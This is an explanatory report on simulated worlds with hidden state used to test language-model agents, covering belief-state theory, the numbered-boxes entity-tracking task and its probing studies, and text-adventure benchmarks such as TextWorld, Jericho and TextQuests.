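# Simulated worlds with hidden state for testing language-model agents

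## World state, observations and turns

Researchers test language models in small simulated worlds, such as a few rooms with objects in them, a bomb with coloured wires, or the order database of an invented shop. In most of these worlds, a program keeps a complete record of the world's state and shows the model only part of it, usually as a few lines of text. To act, the model may have to search for a missing fact or remember one from ten steps earlier. Researchers can compare the full record with the model's answers and actions to find the step where they diverge.

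The system being tested is an *agent*, which consists of a language model and the program that calls it. The agent receives text or images and chooses actions over several turns. A *turn* is one step of the simulation, and an *episode* is one run from the starting state to the end. An *entity* is anything in the world that has a name, such as a room, a key or a customer's order. The *world state* is the complete record of what is true at a given turn. Each entry in that record is a *state variable*, indexed by entity and turn.

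### Two rooms, a chest and a key

An example world has two rooms, a study and a kitchen, with a door between them. Two agents start in the study, where a key lies on the floor beside a chest. Both have the same instructions, which state that the chest starts locked, that the key fits it, and that it is equally likely to hold a coin or a ring. In fact, it holds a coin. Each agent sees the room it is in, anyone else there, and whatever it is carrying. A locked chest looks the same from the outside as an unlocked one.

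On turn 1, agent 1 walks to the kitchen while agent 2 picks up the key. On turn 2, agent 1 waits while agent 2 unlocks the chest but leaves it closed. The table below shows the world state, with one column per turn.

| State variable | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| location[agent 1, t] | study | kitchen | kitchen |
| location[agent 2, t] | study | study | study |
| location[key, t] | study floor | agent 2 | agent 2 |
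| location[chest, t] | study | study | study |
| condition[chest, t] | locked | locked | unlocked |
| contents[chest, t] | coin | coin | coin |

Neither agent sees this table. An *observation* is what the environment sends to one agent at one turn. An agent can use its observations to form a *belief state*, its own record of what it takes the world state to be.

| Turn | Agent 1 observes | Agent 1 would believe | Agent 2 observes | Agent 2 would believe |
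|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | study, agent 2, closed chest, key on floor | key on study floor; chest locked | study, agent 1, closed chest, key on floor | key on study floor; chest locked |
| 2 | kitchen, nobody there | key on study floor (false); chest locked | study, closed chest, key in hand | agent 1 in kitchen; chest locked |
| 3 | kitchen, nobody there | key on study floor (false); chest locked (false) | key turned in lock, closed chest, key in hand | agent 1 in kitchen; chest unlocked |

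By turn 3, agent 1 has two false beliefs. Both were correct when it left the study, but the world has since changed. Agent 2 does better, partly because it can infer that agent 1, which it cannot see, is in the only other room. Neither agent knows what is in the chest.

The *hidden state* is the part of the world state that a given agent has not seen, so it differs from agent to agent. The difference between what the two agents know is an *information asymmetry*. One message from agent 2 would correct both of agent 1's errors, but agent 2 must work out what agent 1 still believes to know that the message is worth sending. *State tracking*, keeping a correct account of the world state as it changes, is therefore harder for an agent with a teammate than for an agent on its own.

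A single observation can also fit several states. If agent 1 walked back into the study, it would see a closed chest, as on turn 1, and could not tell from this whether the lock had been opened. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) give a similar example in *TextWorld*, an engine for text adventures. A game may answer "taken" whether the player takes a blue key or a red apple, so an agent that reads only the latest line cannot tell which one it has taken.

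### The general form

The world state at turn t is sₜ, and agent i's action and observation at that turn are aⁱₜ and oⁱₜ. The *transition rule* T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a¹ₜ, …, aᵐₜ) gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the actions of all m agents. The *observation rule* O(o¹ₜ₊₁, …, oᵐₜ₊₁ | a¹ₜ, …, aᵐₜ, sₜ₊₁) gives the probability of what the agents then observe. In the two-room world, both rules are deterministic. If agent 2 takes the key at turn t, location[key, t+1] becomes "agent 2", and every variable that no action affects keeps its value. Each agent then observes only the contents of its room and hands and the result of its own last action.

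The practice of writing a world as a list of facts, and an action as an edit to that list, comes from planning research. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) held in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* that a program needs a general representation of the world to act intelligently in it. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a problem solver that searches for a sequence of operators leading from an initial world model to one in which the goal is true. In Brachman and Levesque's (2005) textbook example, the operator for pushing an object through a door deletes the facts that place the robot and object in the first room and adds facts that place them in the second. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) uses such a simulation to create a reading test, the bAbI question sets. Characters move about and pick things up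 in the simulated world, and the program prints their actions as a short story and takes the answer to a question such as "Where is the football?" from the state of that world.

The general form of a simulated world with one agent is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six things: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule, a reward for each action in each state, a set of observations and an observation rule. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier history adds nothing if the state is complete. But the agent cannot see the state, so its earlier observations may be its only clue to where an object such as a key is.

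Papers on language models use this vocabulary loosely. *EnvRL*, a 2026 paper on training agents, uses sₜ for the text the agent receives, which is an observation in this report's terms. With that notation, agent 1 in the two-room world would have identical "states" on turns 2 and 3, even though the lock changed.

The version for several agents is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) give each agent its own set of observations and require it to choose its actions from its own history of them. The model reduces to a POMDP when there is only one agent. With two or more, finding the best joint plan for an episode of limited length is much harder, and they prove that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time. They also single out the case in which the agents' combined observations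 always determine the state, so a team could in principle work out the state by sharing what they observe. The two-room team is not such a case, because the coin is hidden from both agents until one of them lifts the lid.

What counts as a turn varies too. Both agents in the example act at the same time, whereas *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a customer-service test, lets only one party act per turn. A world may also change by itself. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) therefore splits the transition rule into two steps, applying the action's direct effect first and then any change the environment makes on its own. In the two-player bomb game in *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), the countdown continues while the models generate text, so the state changes even when they say nothing.

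### Belief as probability

Agent 1's entry "key on the study floor" is a single best guess. A more careful agent would note that agent 2 had been standing next to the key and might well have taken it. Kaelbling and colleagues consider using the most probable state as the belief state and reject it as insufficient in general, because an agent must take its own uncertainty into account: a lost robot ought to stop and read a sign, which it will not do if it has simply settled on the likeliest corridor. Their belief state b assigns a probability b(s) to every possible world state s. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

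b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition rule to the old belief. The factor in front of it weights each candidate state by how likely the new observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. An agent that does this correctly can discard its history, because the history contains no further information about the present state.

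Few language-model agents explicitly calculate probabilities for the possible hidden states of their world. *Agent-BRACE*, a 2026 paper on long tasks, points out that the classical methods for doing so assume a finite list of states and known rules, whereas a text world is open-ended. Instead, the program usually pastes past observations into the prompt and leaves the model to draw its own conclusions, so the updating of beliefs stays implicit, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) observes. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) objects that accumulating text is not the same as maintaining a belief, and it moves the calculation into a separate module that gives the model only the resulting probabilities. The objection has force because, although a full transcript contains everything the agent has seen, the model has to combine that information afresh at every turn.

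Written notes lie in between. In the bomb search task from *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), each agent keeps a short text about the world. After inspecting bomb 1, for example, an agent changes its entry from "unknown" to "red". *Agent-BRACE* criticises several systems with written summaries for keeping only the most likely account, and instead attaches a degree of certainty, in words, to each claim. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), a summary need not recover the true state as long as it preserves the differences between histories that affect what the agent could observe later, so an agent that will never need the chest could forget the key.

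### Hidden and fixed, hidden and changing

Facts hidden from an agent may be fixed for the whole episode or change during it. A bomb's colour code and the team's progress in defusing it may both be hidden from an agent in another room. The code is set before the episode starts, so an agent that has inspected the bomb once can rely on its note of the code until the end. Progress changes with every correct cut, so a note that one wire remains may be out of date a turn later, and the agent in the other room will see no sign of the change. In the two-room world, the coin is a fixed fact and the lock is a changing one.

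Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate fixed hidden state with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. Listening loses it 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Because listening does not move the tiger, the transition rule leaves the agent's belief unchanged, and evidence accumulates from one listen to the next. If the agent starts from even odds and hears the tiger on the left, the probability of "left" rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door would then be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, so listening again is better. If the agent hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to 0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7 points. The best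 long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the other side. If listening is only 65% reliable, the difference has to be five.

An example of the changing kind is an agent in a row of four squares. The agent recognises the third square, the goal, when it arrives there, but the other three look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and an agent that would hit a wall stays put. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four squares. It probably either moved from square 1 to square 2 or was already against the eastern wall. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.10, 0.16,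 0 and 0.74. The agent saw the same blank square both times, and it learned a good deal about its position only because it knew how its own moves change the state. Agent 1, alone in its kitchen, has a harder version of this problem because it would need to reason about agent 2's moves.

### Where the state is kept

In a text adventure, a program stores the world state in its variables, applies the transition rule and prints the observations.

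Customer-service tests keep much of the hidden state in a database. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built two databases, one for a shop and one for an airline. Neither the agent nor the customer can see their contents directly. The agent reads or changes them by calling functions, such as one that returns items from a delivered order, and the same call on the same data always has the same effect. The customer is a *simulated user*, a second language model that plays the person the agent serves, and its replies vary from run to run. Its private instructions are also part of the hidden state. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on customer-records software, the agent does not observe the raw records, the user's instructions or the criteria for judging the final result. Barres and colleagues add a second database for the customer's phone. The agent can switch on roaming for the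 line, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to ask the customer to do it.

A language model can also hold the state itself, as when it hosts a game of Hangman and thinks of a secret word. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that standard chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning between turns, so by the second guess the word may no longer exist anywhere.

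## Following objects through numbered boxes

In the simplest tests of state tracking, the model reads a text about a small world and answers a question about the world's final state, without taking any actions. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built a test of this kind that several later studies reuse. Its world has seven numbered boxes, each of which can hold up to three objects. The text lists the contents of every box, then describes up to twelve operations, each of which puts new objects into a box, removes objects from one, or moves objects between two boxes. It ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Box 6 contains", for the model to complete.

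The text describes the starting state and every change to it. It never gives the contents of a box after a change, so the model has to apply the transition rule itself.

### One instance by hand

The example below is from Kim and Schuster. The state variable is contents[box, t], and t = 1 is the starting description. "Put" adds an object to the contents of the named box, "remove" deletes it, and "move" deletes it from one box and adds it to another.

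| t | Sentence | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 | Box 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (starting description) | painting | bell | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical | disk, wire | glass, knife |
| 2 | Move the glass from Box 6 to Box 4. | painting | bell | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire | knife |
| 3 | Put the gift into Box 5. | painting | bell | guitar | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife |
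| 4 | Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6. | painting | bell | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
| 5 | Put the milk into Box 4. | painting | bell | empty | egg, mirror, sheet | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |
| 6 | Remove the mirror and the sheet from Box 3. | painting | bell | empty | egg | chemical, glass, milk | disk, wire, gift | knife, guitar |

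Box 6 ends up with the knife and the guitar. A model that copied the starting contents would answer "the glass and the knife", and one that used only the last sentence about Box 6 would answer "the guitar". Both would be wrong, because a correct answer must name every object in the box and no others, in any order.

Some boxes are much easier to track than others. No operation touches Boxes 0 and 1, so a model can answer questions about them by copying from the first sentence, whereas two operations touch Box 4 and two touch Box 6. The full test asks about all seven boxes at the start and after each of twelve operations, which makes 91 questions per scenario. Since an operation changes at most two boxes, many of those questions are about boxes that few or no operations have touched. Kim and Schuster therefore report accuracy separately for each number of operations on the queried box. *Code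 Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that Llama 7B scored 28.67% overall, an average that combines 97.93% on untouched boxes with 4.34% on all the others.

### Shortcuts the generator has to block

The box task grew out of doubts about an earlier result. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) gave language models descriptions of seven beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour, mix or drain them. A classifier that read the models' internal activations identified the state of about 75% of the beakers. Kim and Schuster reanalysed the data and found that 62.7% of the beaker states were the same as at the start. Many of the others were empty, which was clear from a single instruction to drain the beaker. Only 12.4% of the cases required combining the starting state with later changes. The classifier got 3.1% of those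 right, compared with 86.8% of the easy ones.

In the box task, a program samples the starting state and the operations at random, records the true contents of each box and allows only operations that are possible in the current state. It draws the objects from 100 ordinary nouns, such as "book", "rock" and "brain", that could plausibly fit in any box, so knowing where things usually belong doesn't help. It has no operation that empties a box outright, because the sentence describing it would reveal the answer on its own. The program also excludes from the test any pattern of object counts that appears in the worked examples or training data, so a model cannot reuse an old answer with new nouns. As a baseline, Kim and Schuster use a guesser that randomly chooses up to three objects from those mentioned in the same clause as the queried box.

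One regularity remains in the basic version. Every sentence names the objects it affects, so the last sentence to mention an object gives its location. In the example, the last mention of the guitar puts it in Box 6, the only mention of the knife puts it there too, and the last mention of the glass puts it in Box 4. A reader can answer the question from these mentions without working out any intermediate state. Two harder versions remove this regularity. One includes sentences such as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 6", which do not name what moves. The other has, for instance, a red guitar and a blue one, and omits the colour when the box in question holds only one guitar. The reader then has to know what the box currently holds to tell which guitar moved.

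### Code training and model size

Kim and Schuster gave several models two worked examples each before testing them. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the boxes' starting contents. A GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, consistently beat the baseline and still got more than a quarter of the boxes right after seven operations. On the two harder versions, its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew. GPT-4 did considerably better on every version, though it also got worse with more operations.

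The GPT-3.5 models had trained on a lot of code, while GPT-3 had trained mainly on ordinary text. Code might help because writing it correctly requires tracking the values of variables. OpenAI had disclosed too little about its models to show whether it did, so Kim and colleagues compared open models with versions of the same models that had trained further on code. The code version was clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and for DeepSeek at 7 billion. The gains were small for Llama 2 at 7 billion and Gemma at 8 billion. Further training on mathematics brought no consistent improvement, though some of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets.

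The code models in these pairs had also trained for longer, on 500 billion extra tokens (words or pieces of words) for Code Llama and 2 trillion for DeepSeek-Coder. No model in the comparison had trained on the same amount of extra ordinary text. The results show that training on a lot of extra code helps, but they don't rule out that extra ordinary text would help too.

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) dispute the idea that tracking requires a large model with special training. They replaced the boxes with short stories in which someone tidying a room moves up to four objects between places such as a basket and a drawer, then asked where one of the objects ended up.

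They also tested 48 people, who had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. When people had to supply the answer, their accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object in one place to 65.0% for three objects with interleaved moves. When they chose between two answers, it fell from 89.0% to 76.0%. The true averages may be a little lower, since the analysis left out anyone who scored below 50% on a task. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had close to perfect accuracy at every level.

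Drożdż and Heilbron tested smaller models by comparing the probabilities they assigned to two continuations of the story, one in which the character picks the object up from the right place and one in which the character picks it up from a wrong place. Accuracy in the Pythia models rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters to 89.6% at 12 billion, and reached the human level at 410 million. The smallest model in which the earlier work had found robust tracking was more than ten times the size of the 410-million-parameter model.

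The two sets of results conflict less than this suggests. The stories ask where one object is, whereas the box task asks for everything in one place and gives no credit for a partial list. Each story offers two choices, so guessing is right half the time. In the paper's sample stories, the answer is always the last place mentioned with the object. In several of the sample pairs, the wrong continuation names a place that hasn't come up in the story, so a model could reject it without tracking any moves. Accuracy stayed within three percentage points when the stories used made-up words or absurd objects, which rules out guessing from where objects are usually kept, but not the use of these other cues. Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that Pythia's training data included code, so their study cannot show that tracking develops without it.

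Small models can learn the box task too. Kim and Schuster trained T5-base, which has roughly 250 million parameters, on examples of the task, and it became nearly perfect on new starting states. Its accuracy dropped substantially when the test used different words for the same operations.

### A running record, or a search when asked

A model could get the right answer by updating the contents of every box after each sentence, as in the table above, or by waiting for the question and then looking up the relevant sentences. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of three open models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, to find out which method they use.

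A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a weighted sum of those numbers. Tang and colleagues trained their main probes on the last token before the answer, the word "the" in "Box 1 contains the". One set of 100 probes, one for each possible object, predicted which of the seven boxes held that object, or that it was in none. These probes should succeed if the model has a record of the whole world at that point. Another 100 predicted only whether each object was in the queried box.

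Most of the 100 objects are absent from any given text, so a probe could score well by always answering "not present". Accuracy on the objects that the text mentions is more informative. On those objects, CodeLlama-13B's probes for the whole world stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12, while its probes for the queried box came close to 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the relevant facts once the question names a box, rather than keeping a running record.

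They also looked for a record of what each box held at that point by probing the box number in each operation sentence, but the probes did poorly. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes identified only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they identified were actually there. They also tested whether the model applies the operations one at a time as it moves up through its layers. If it did, a box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Both became readable at around the same layers, which suggests that the model combines the operations in parallel.

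The figure of 0.9 overstates how well the probes for the queried box worked. They found 63% of the objects in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were correct. CodeLlama-13B was also bad at the task itself. Without worked examples in the prompt, it answered 1.4% to 23.1% of questions fully correctly, depending on the number of operations, compared with 26.4% to 56.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. A model that usually gets the answer wrong may lack a record because it cannot do the task, although the comparison across layers used only questions that the models had answered correctly.

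A probe can also be too weak to find information that a model has, or so strong that it produces a record the model never made. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026) shows both problems with the bAbI stories, in which characters carry objects from room to room. A linear probe on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B got 42.0% of object locations right. Liu then built a decoder that works out where each person is and who is holding what, carries those values from sentence to sentence, and places each held object with its holder. It got 98.1% right. But the same decoder got 98.5% from the model's input embeddings, the fixed numbers that stand for each word before the model has done any processing, so the decoder was doing the tracking.

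Altering the activations and observing what happens to the answer avoids this problem. Oh and Demberg (2026) did this with four Gemma and Llama models on a smaller task in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. Three boxes hold one object each, a sentence swaps the contents of two of them, and a question asks what one box now contains. Oh and Demberg ran a model on two texts that differed in one detail, copied activations from one run into the other at a chosen token and layer, and checked whether the answer changed.

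The object's identity reached the answer directly from the place where the text first mentioned the object. If the model had rewritten the boxes' contents at the swap, the identity should have come through the updated box. The swap affected only which of the original boxes the model looked up. When asked about Box R after a swap with Box S, it retrieved what Box S had held at the start. In Gemma2-9B, just 38 of the 672 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, were enough to pick the right object 89% of the time. The complete model was right every time, so poor performance cannot explain why it kept no rewritten record here. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide that the model searches when it is asked the question, though it comes from a simpler world.

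### Removal as a suppression tag

Removed objects are a problem for a model that searches the text when asked, because their names still appear beside the number of the box they used to be in. Tang and colleagues compared a model's scores for possible next words with and without a "remove" sentence in the text. Adding the sentence raised the scores of most of the objects mentioned, but the removed object gained less than the others and so dropped in the ranking. It dropped even when it was removed from a box other than the one in the question.

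This suggested that the model attaches a "removed" tag to the object alone, recording something like "the jar is gone" rather than "the jar is gone from Box 2". To test this, Tang and colleagues erased the tag from the activations. Erasing it at the object's name in the "remove" sentence made the model list the object again. Erasing it at the box number made no difference, even though a probe could read the tag more accurately there.

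In the original task, this method of removal never leads to a wrong answer. There is only one object of each kind, and the generator never removes an object from a box that does not contain it, so an object that has left its box is no longer anywhere in the world. Tang and colleagues predicted that the models would fail if either condition was broken or an object came back, and they wrote 300 texts for each of these three situations. The percentages below show how often the model wrongly left the object out.

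| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box that does not hold the object | The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects of the same kind | There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An object that comes back | The peach is in Box 1. Remove it, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

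The pill and peach examples are clear, though a human reader might take "Box 0" in the hat example for a typo. Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures with hats and pills, but in only 24% of CodeLlama-13B's failures with the returning peach, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two sentences right. Llama-3.1-70B almost never lost the peach, so it can't be relying only on a permanent tag on the object. Tang and colleagues found signs of a second, box-specific mechanism, but it was too weak to override the tag.

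### With and without written reasoning

The three models in this study answered immediately by continuing the sentence, without writing out any reasoning. Gemma-4-26b, a newer model, also loses track of objects when it has to answer immediately. In a test described in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), it located an object with perfect accuracy after one swap, but with between 40% and 75% accuracy after three or four. It could still report the last swap correctly every time, so it had access to the events but failed to update the state.

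Written reasoning lets a model record the contents of each box after each sentence and reread them later. On an object-swapping task, it raised the accuracy of three 2022 models from near chance to between 53% and 85%, according to the survey of earlier tests in *WMIP* (2026). Tang and colleagues suggest that such gains arise partly because the tag at the box number, which would support correct removal, fades as the text gets longer, and writing out the steps divides the task into shorter stretches.

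*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested how reasoning affects an agent that acts. The agent has to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching any locked ones. Messages occasionally announce that a file's lock has been toggled, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can always work this out from the starting values and the events since. When Qwen3-8B issued commands directly, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. When it reasoned before each command, the figure was between 1.4% and 2.3%. The conclusion that models keep no running record therefore applies to a single pass through a text, and may not hold for agents that reason at every turn.

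Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt added little in short episodes if the agent also reasoned afresh, and could do harm if it didn't. Mouseli and Moayedi picked out 75 moments when an event had locked a file that the agent had earlier correctly noted as unlocked. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file 31 times with its old notes in view and 10 times with them removed. Even with fresh reasoning, it made the mistake 21 times. The belief notes that agents keep in the bomb search can go out of date in the same way. Replacing reasoning with an accurate table of every file's lock status and location did not bring the same benefit. Reasoning afresh at every turn also takes time, which is scarce in the two-player bomb game.

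## Text adventures in which a program holds the state

In the box task, the text describes every change and the model only has to keep track of them. In a text adventure, the model causes most of the changes itself by typing commands, and it has to learn the rules of the world by trying things. Infocom's 1980 game *Zork I* starts the player in a field beside a boarded-up white house. The aim is to collect treasures from the caverns underneath and put them in a trophy case, for up to 350 points.

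### One command in Zork I

The program behind such a game usually stores the world as a tree of objects, where each object's parent is whatever contains it. For example, a mailbox's parent is the field it stands in, and the parent of the leaflet inside is the mailbox. The player is also an object in the tree. Objects have properties too, such as being open or closed. The table shows a small part of the world state as the player types "open mailbox" on turn 1 and "take leaflet" on turn 2.

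| State variable | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| parent[player, t] | field | field | field |
| parent[mailbox, t] | field | field | field |
| open[mailbox, t] | no | yes | yes |
| parent[leaflet, t] | mailbox | mailbox | player |

The opening description mentions the mailbox but not the leaflet, because the mailbox is closed. When the player types "open mailbox", the *parser*, the part of the program that interprets commands, matches "open" to an action and "mailbox" to an object within reach. The program then looks up the rule for opening things, which requires that the object can be opened and is closed. It checks the stored state and, because the mailbox meets both conditions, changes open[mailbox] to "yes" and tells the player that there is a leaflet inside.

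That line covers one object in a large world. Underground, a thief wanders from room to room stealing treasures, and the player finds out only by meeting him or noticing that something is missing. Refusals can also be informative. If the player tries to read the leaflet before opening the mailbox, the program replies that no leaflet is visible. For a word outside its vocabulary, it replies that the word is unknown, so a player who guessed "leaflet" would learn that the game has one somewhere.

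### Generated games and commercial games

Two research tools that predate language-model agents made text adventures usable for experiments. Their designers wanted to train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves through repeated attempts and rewards. This requires many games, or many replays of the same one.

TextWorld, by Côté and colleagues, supplies the games. It stores the world as a set of logical facts, and each rule uses up some facts and produces others, much as the operators in STRIPS do. The rule for taking an object o out of a container c in room r looks like this:

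at(player, r), at(c, r), open(c), in(o, c) → at(player, r), at(c, r), open(c), in(o, inventory)

The first three facts appear on both sides, so they remain true after the action. The fact that o is in c appears only on the left, so the action removes it.

To make a game, the generator lays out rooms and objects, applies a possible action, then applies another that the first has made possible, and so on. It makes the final state the goal. It can also start from a goal and work backwards, adding whatever each step requires, such as a locked door and its key. Both methods produce a list of commands that wins the game, so every game has a solution. An experimenter can also set the difficulty. For example, *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a collection of game tests for language models, varies the number of rooms, the obstacles and the rooms that serve only as distractions.

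A game that is solvable at the start can become unwinnable. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *TALES*, a suite of text-adventure tests that includes ten TextWorld games, that some actions lead to a dead state that the player can escape only by resetting the game. In a cooking game, for example, the player might eat an ingredient that the recipe needs.

Jericho, which Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) describe in *Interactive Fiction Games*, runs games that people wrote for human players. It reads the object tree from the running game's memory, so an experimenter can look up where the player is, what is in the room, and whether the last command changed anything. Jericho can also save the game's state and return to it later.

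Jericho can use these functions to list the *valid actions* at any point, meaning the commands that would change the world. It fills in templates such as "put ___ in ___" with nearby objects, tries each command, checks whether the tree has changed, and restores the saved state before trying the next one. Examining an object usually changes only what the player knows, so the list may leave out a command that would reveal a clue.

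A list of valid commands may also give away hidden state. If the list includes unlocking a chest with the brass key, the player no longer has to find out which key fits. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) therefore concentrates on agents that play without the list. Cui and colleagues measured how much this kind of help improves the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on TextWorld games. The model scored 18% with a minimal prompt, 32% when the prompt gave the general forms of command, and 39% when it listed the valid commands at each step.

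### TextQuests

Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built *TextQuests* from 25 Infocom games, including the three *Zork* games, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* and the detective story *Deadline*. It runs the original game files through Jericho. The games can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of precise actions.

At each step, the model receives the game's latest text and the complete history, and returns brief reasoning and one command. It has no external tools, so it can't draw a map or keep a separate notebook. A run stops when the model finishes the game or reaches 500 steps.

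Each model plays each game once without clues and once with them. The clues are the full text of InvisiClues, Infocom's official hint booklets, which answer questions about each puzzle with increasingly explicit hints. For the control panel at the dam in *Zork I*, they explain that the player can turn the bolt, that this takes the wrench, and that the panel must be active first. In both runs, the model also gets the text of the printed extras from the original boxes, because some puzzles are impossible without them.

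Phan and colleagues measure progress by labelled checkpoints, which are objectives the player must reach to finish the game. They separately score harmful actions, such as hurting other characters.

The agent can return to any earlier step with a "restore" command, as human players do with saved games, so it can walk into a dangerous room, see what is there, and go back. Restoring changes only the game world. The transcript still contains everything from the abandoned attempt, so the agent has to work out which of its past observations remain true. Even so, progress after 500 steps was more than 10% higher with the command for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% higher for the weaker Grok 3 Mini.

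The table gives results from August 2025 for a selection of the 22 models.

| Model | Progress without clues | Progress with clues | Games finished with clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8% | 70.0% | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.9% | 68.0% | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 31.2% | 61.4% | 3 |
| o3 | 30.9% | 60.4% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.2% | 60.6% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 37.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.2% | 23.8% | 0 |
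| Llama 4 Scout | 4.8% | 7.7% | 0 |

No model finished any game without clues. More time would not have changed the results much. With 800 steps, GPT-5 reached 41.2% without clues and 74.7% with them.

The runs with clues separate the difficulty of working out a puzzle from the difficulty of carrying out the solution. A model with the booklet in its prompt no longer has to discover how the dam works, but it still has to find the wrench, carry it to the right room and do things in the right order. Even with the booklets, GPT-5 failed to finish 20 of the 25 games. Weak models gained little from them, which suggests that they were failing at carrying out solutions before the puzzles became the obstacle.

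### Losing one's place

In a Hugging Face post about the test (2025), Phan and colleagues report that as the history grows past 100,000 tokens, models wrongly treat an item as already picked up, or walk in circles. In *Zork I*, one model recalled dropping a matchbook in the Studio when it had dropped it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, most models climbed a cliff and then struggled to get down, although they only had to reverse their directions from the climb, which were still in the prompt.

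The leading models also got lost in the *Zork I* maze, where many rooms have the same description. An agent there is like the one in the row of identical squares, which could work out where it was only from its own moves. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) quotes Claude Opus 4.5 planning to drop items to mark its path through the maze, and considers this redundant because the model could retrace its steps from the chat history. That seems too harsh, because a list of moves doesn't show whether a familiar-looking room is the same room or another one like it, and human players traditionally drop objects to tell. Claude's mistake was using its lantern as a marker in one run, which left it without light when it later entered a dark area.

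Cui and colleagues find such errors automatically by replaying a finished game and comparing each command with the true state. Their program flags a command if it refers to something that never existed in the game, no longer exists, or is in another room where the player left it. It also counts failed commands that the agent keeps repeating. Across 76 model configurations and all the tasks in the suite, the median was 32 errors per game, while the ten best models made between 4.4 and 9.5. The count can't cover bad strategy, because a wasted step looks the same as sensible exploration in the replay.

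Several Claude models released after Opus 4.6 failed in a stranger way. Instead of stopping after one command, they often wrote the game's reply, then their own next command, and so on to an invented ending, which they afterwards treated as fact. Cui and colleagues found this in 478 of 1,100 responses by Claude Opus 4.8, and its average best score on matched games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%. The game still held the correct world state, but the model based its beliefs on a transcript that was partly invented. Giving the model a tool that submits a single action solved the problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 no longer needs it.

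### Scores in 2026

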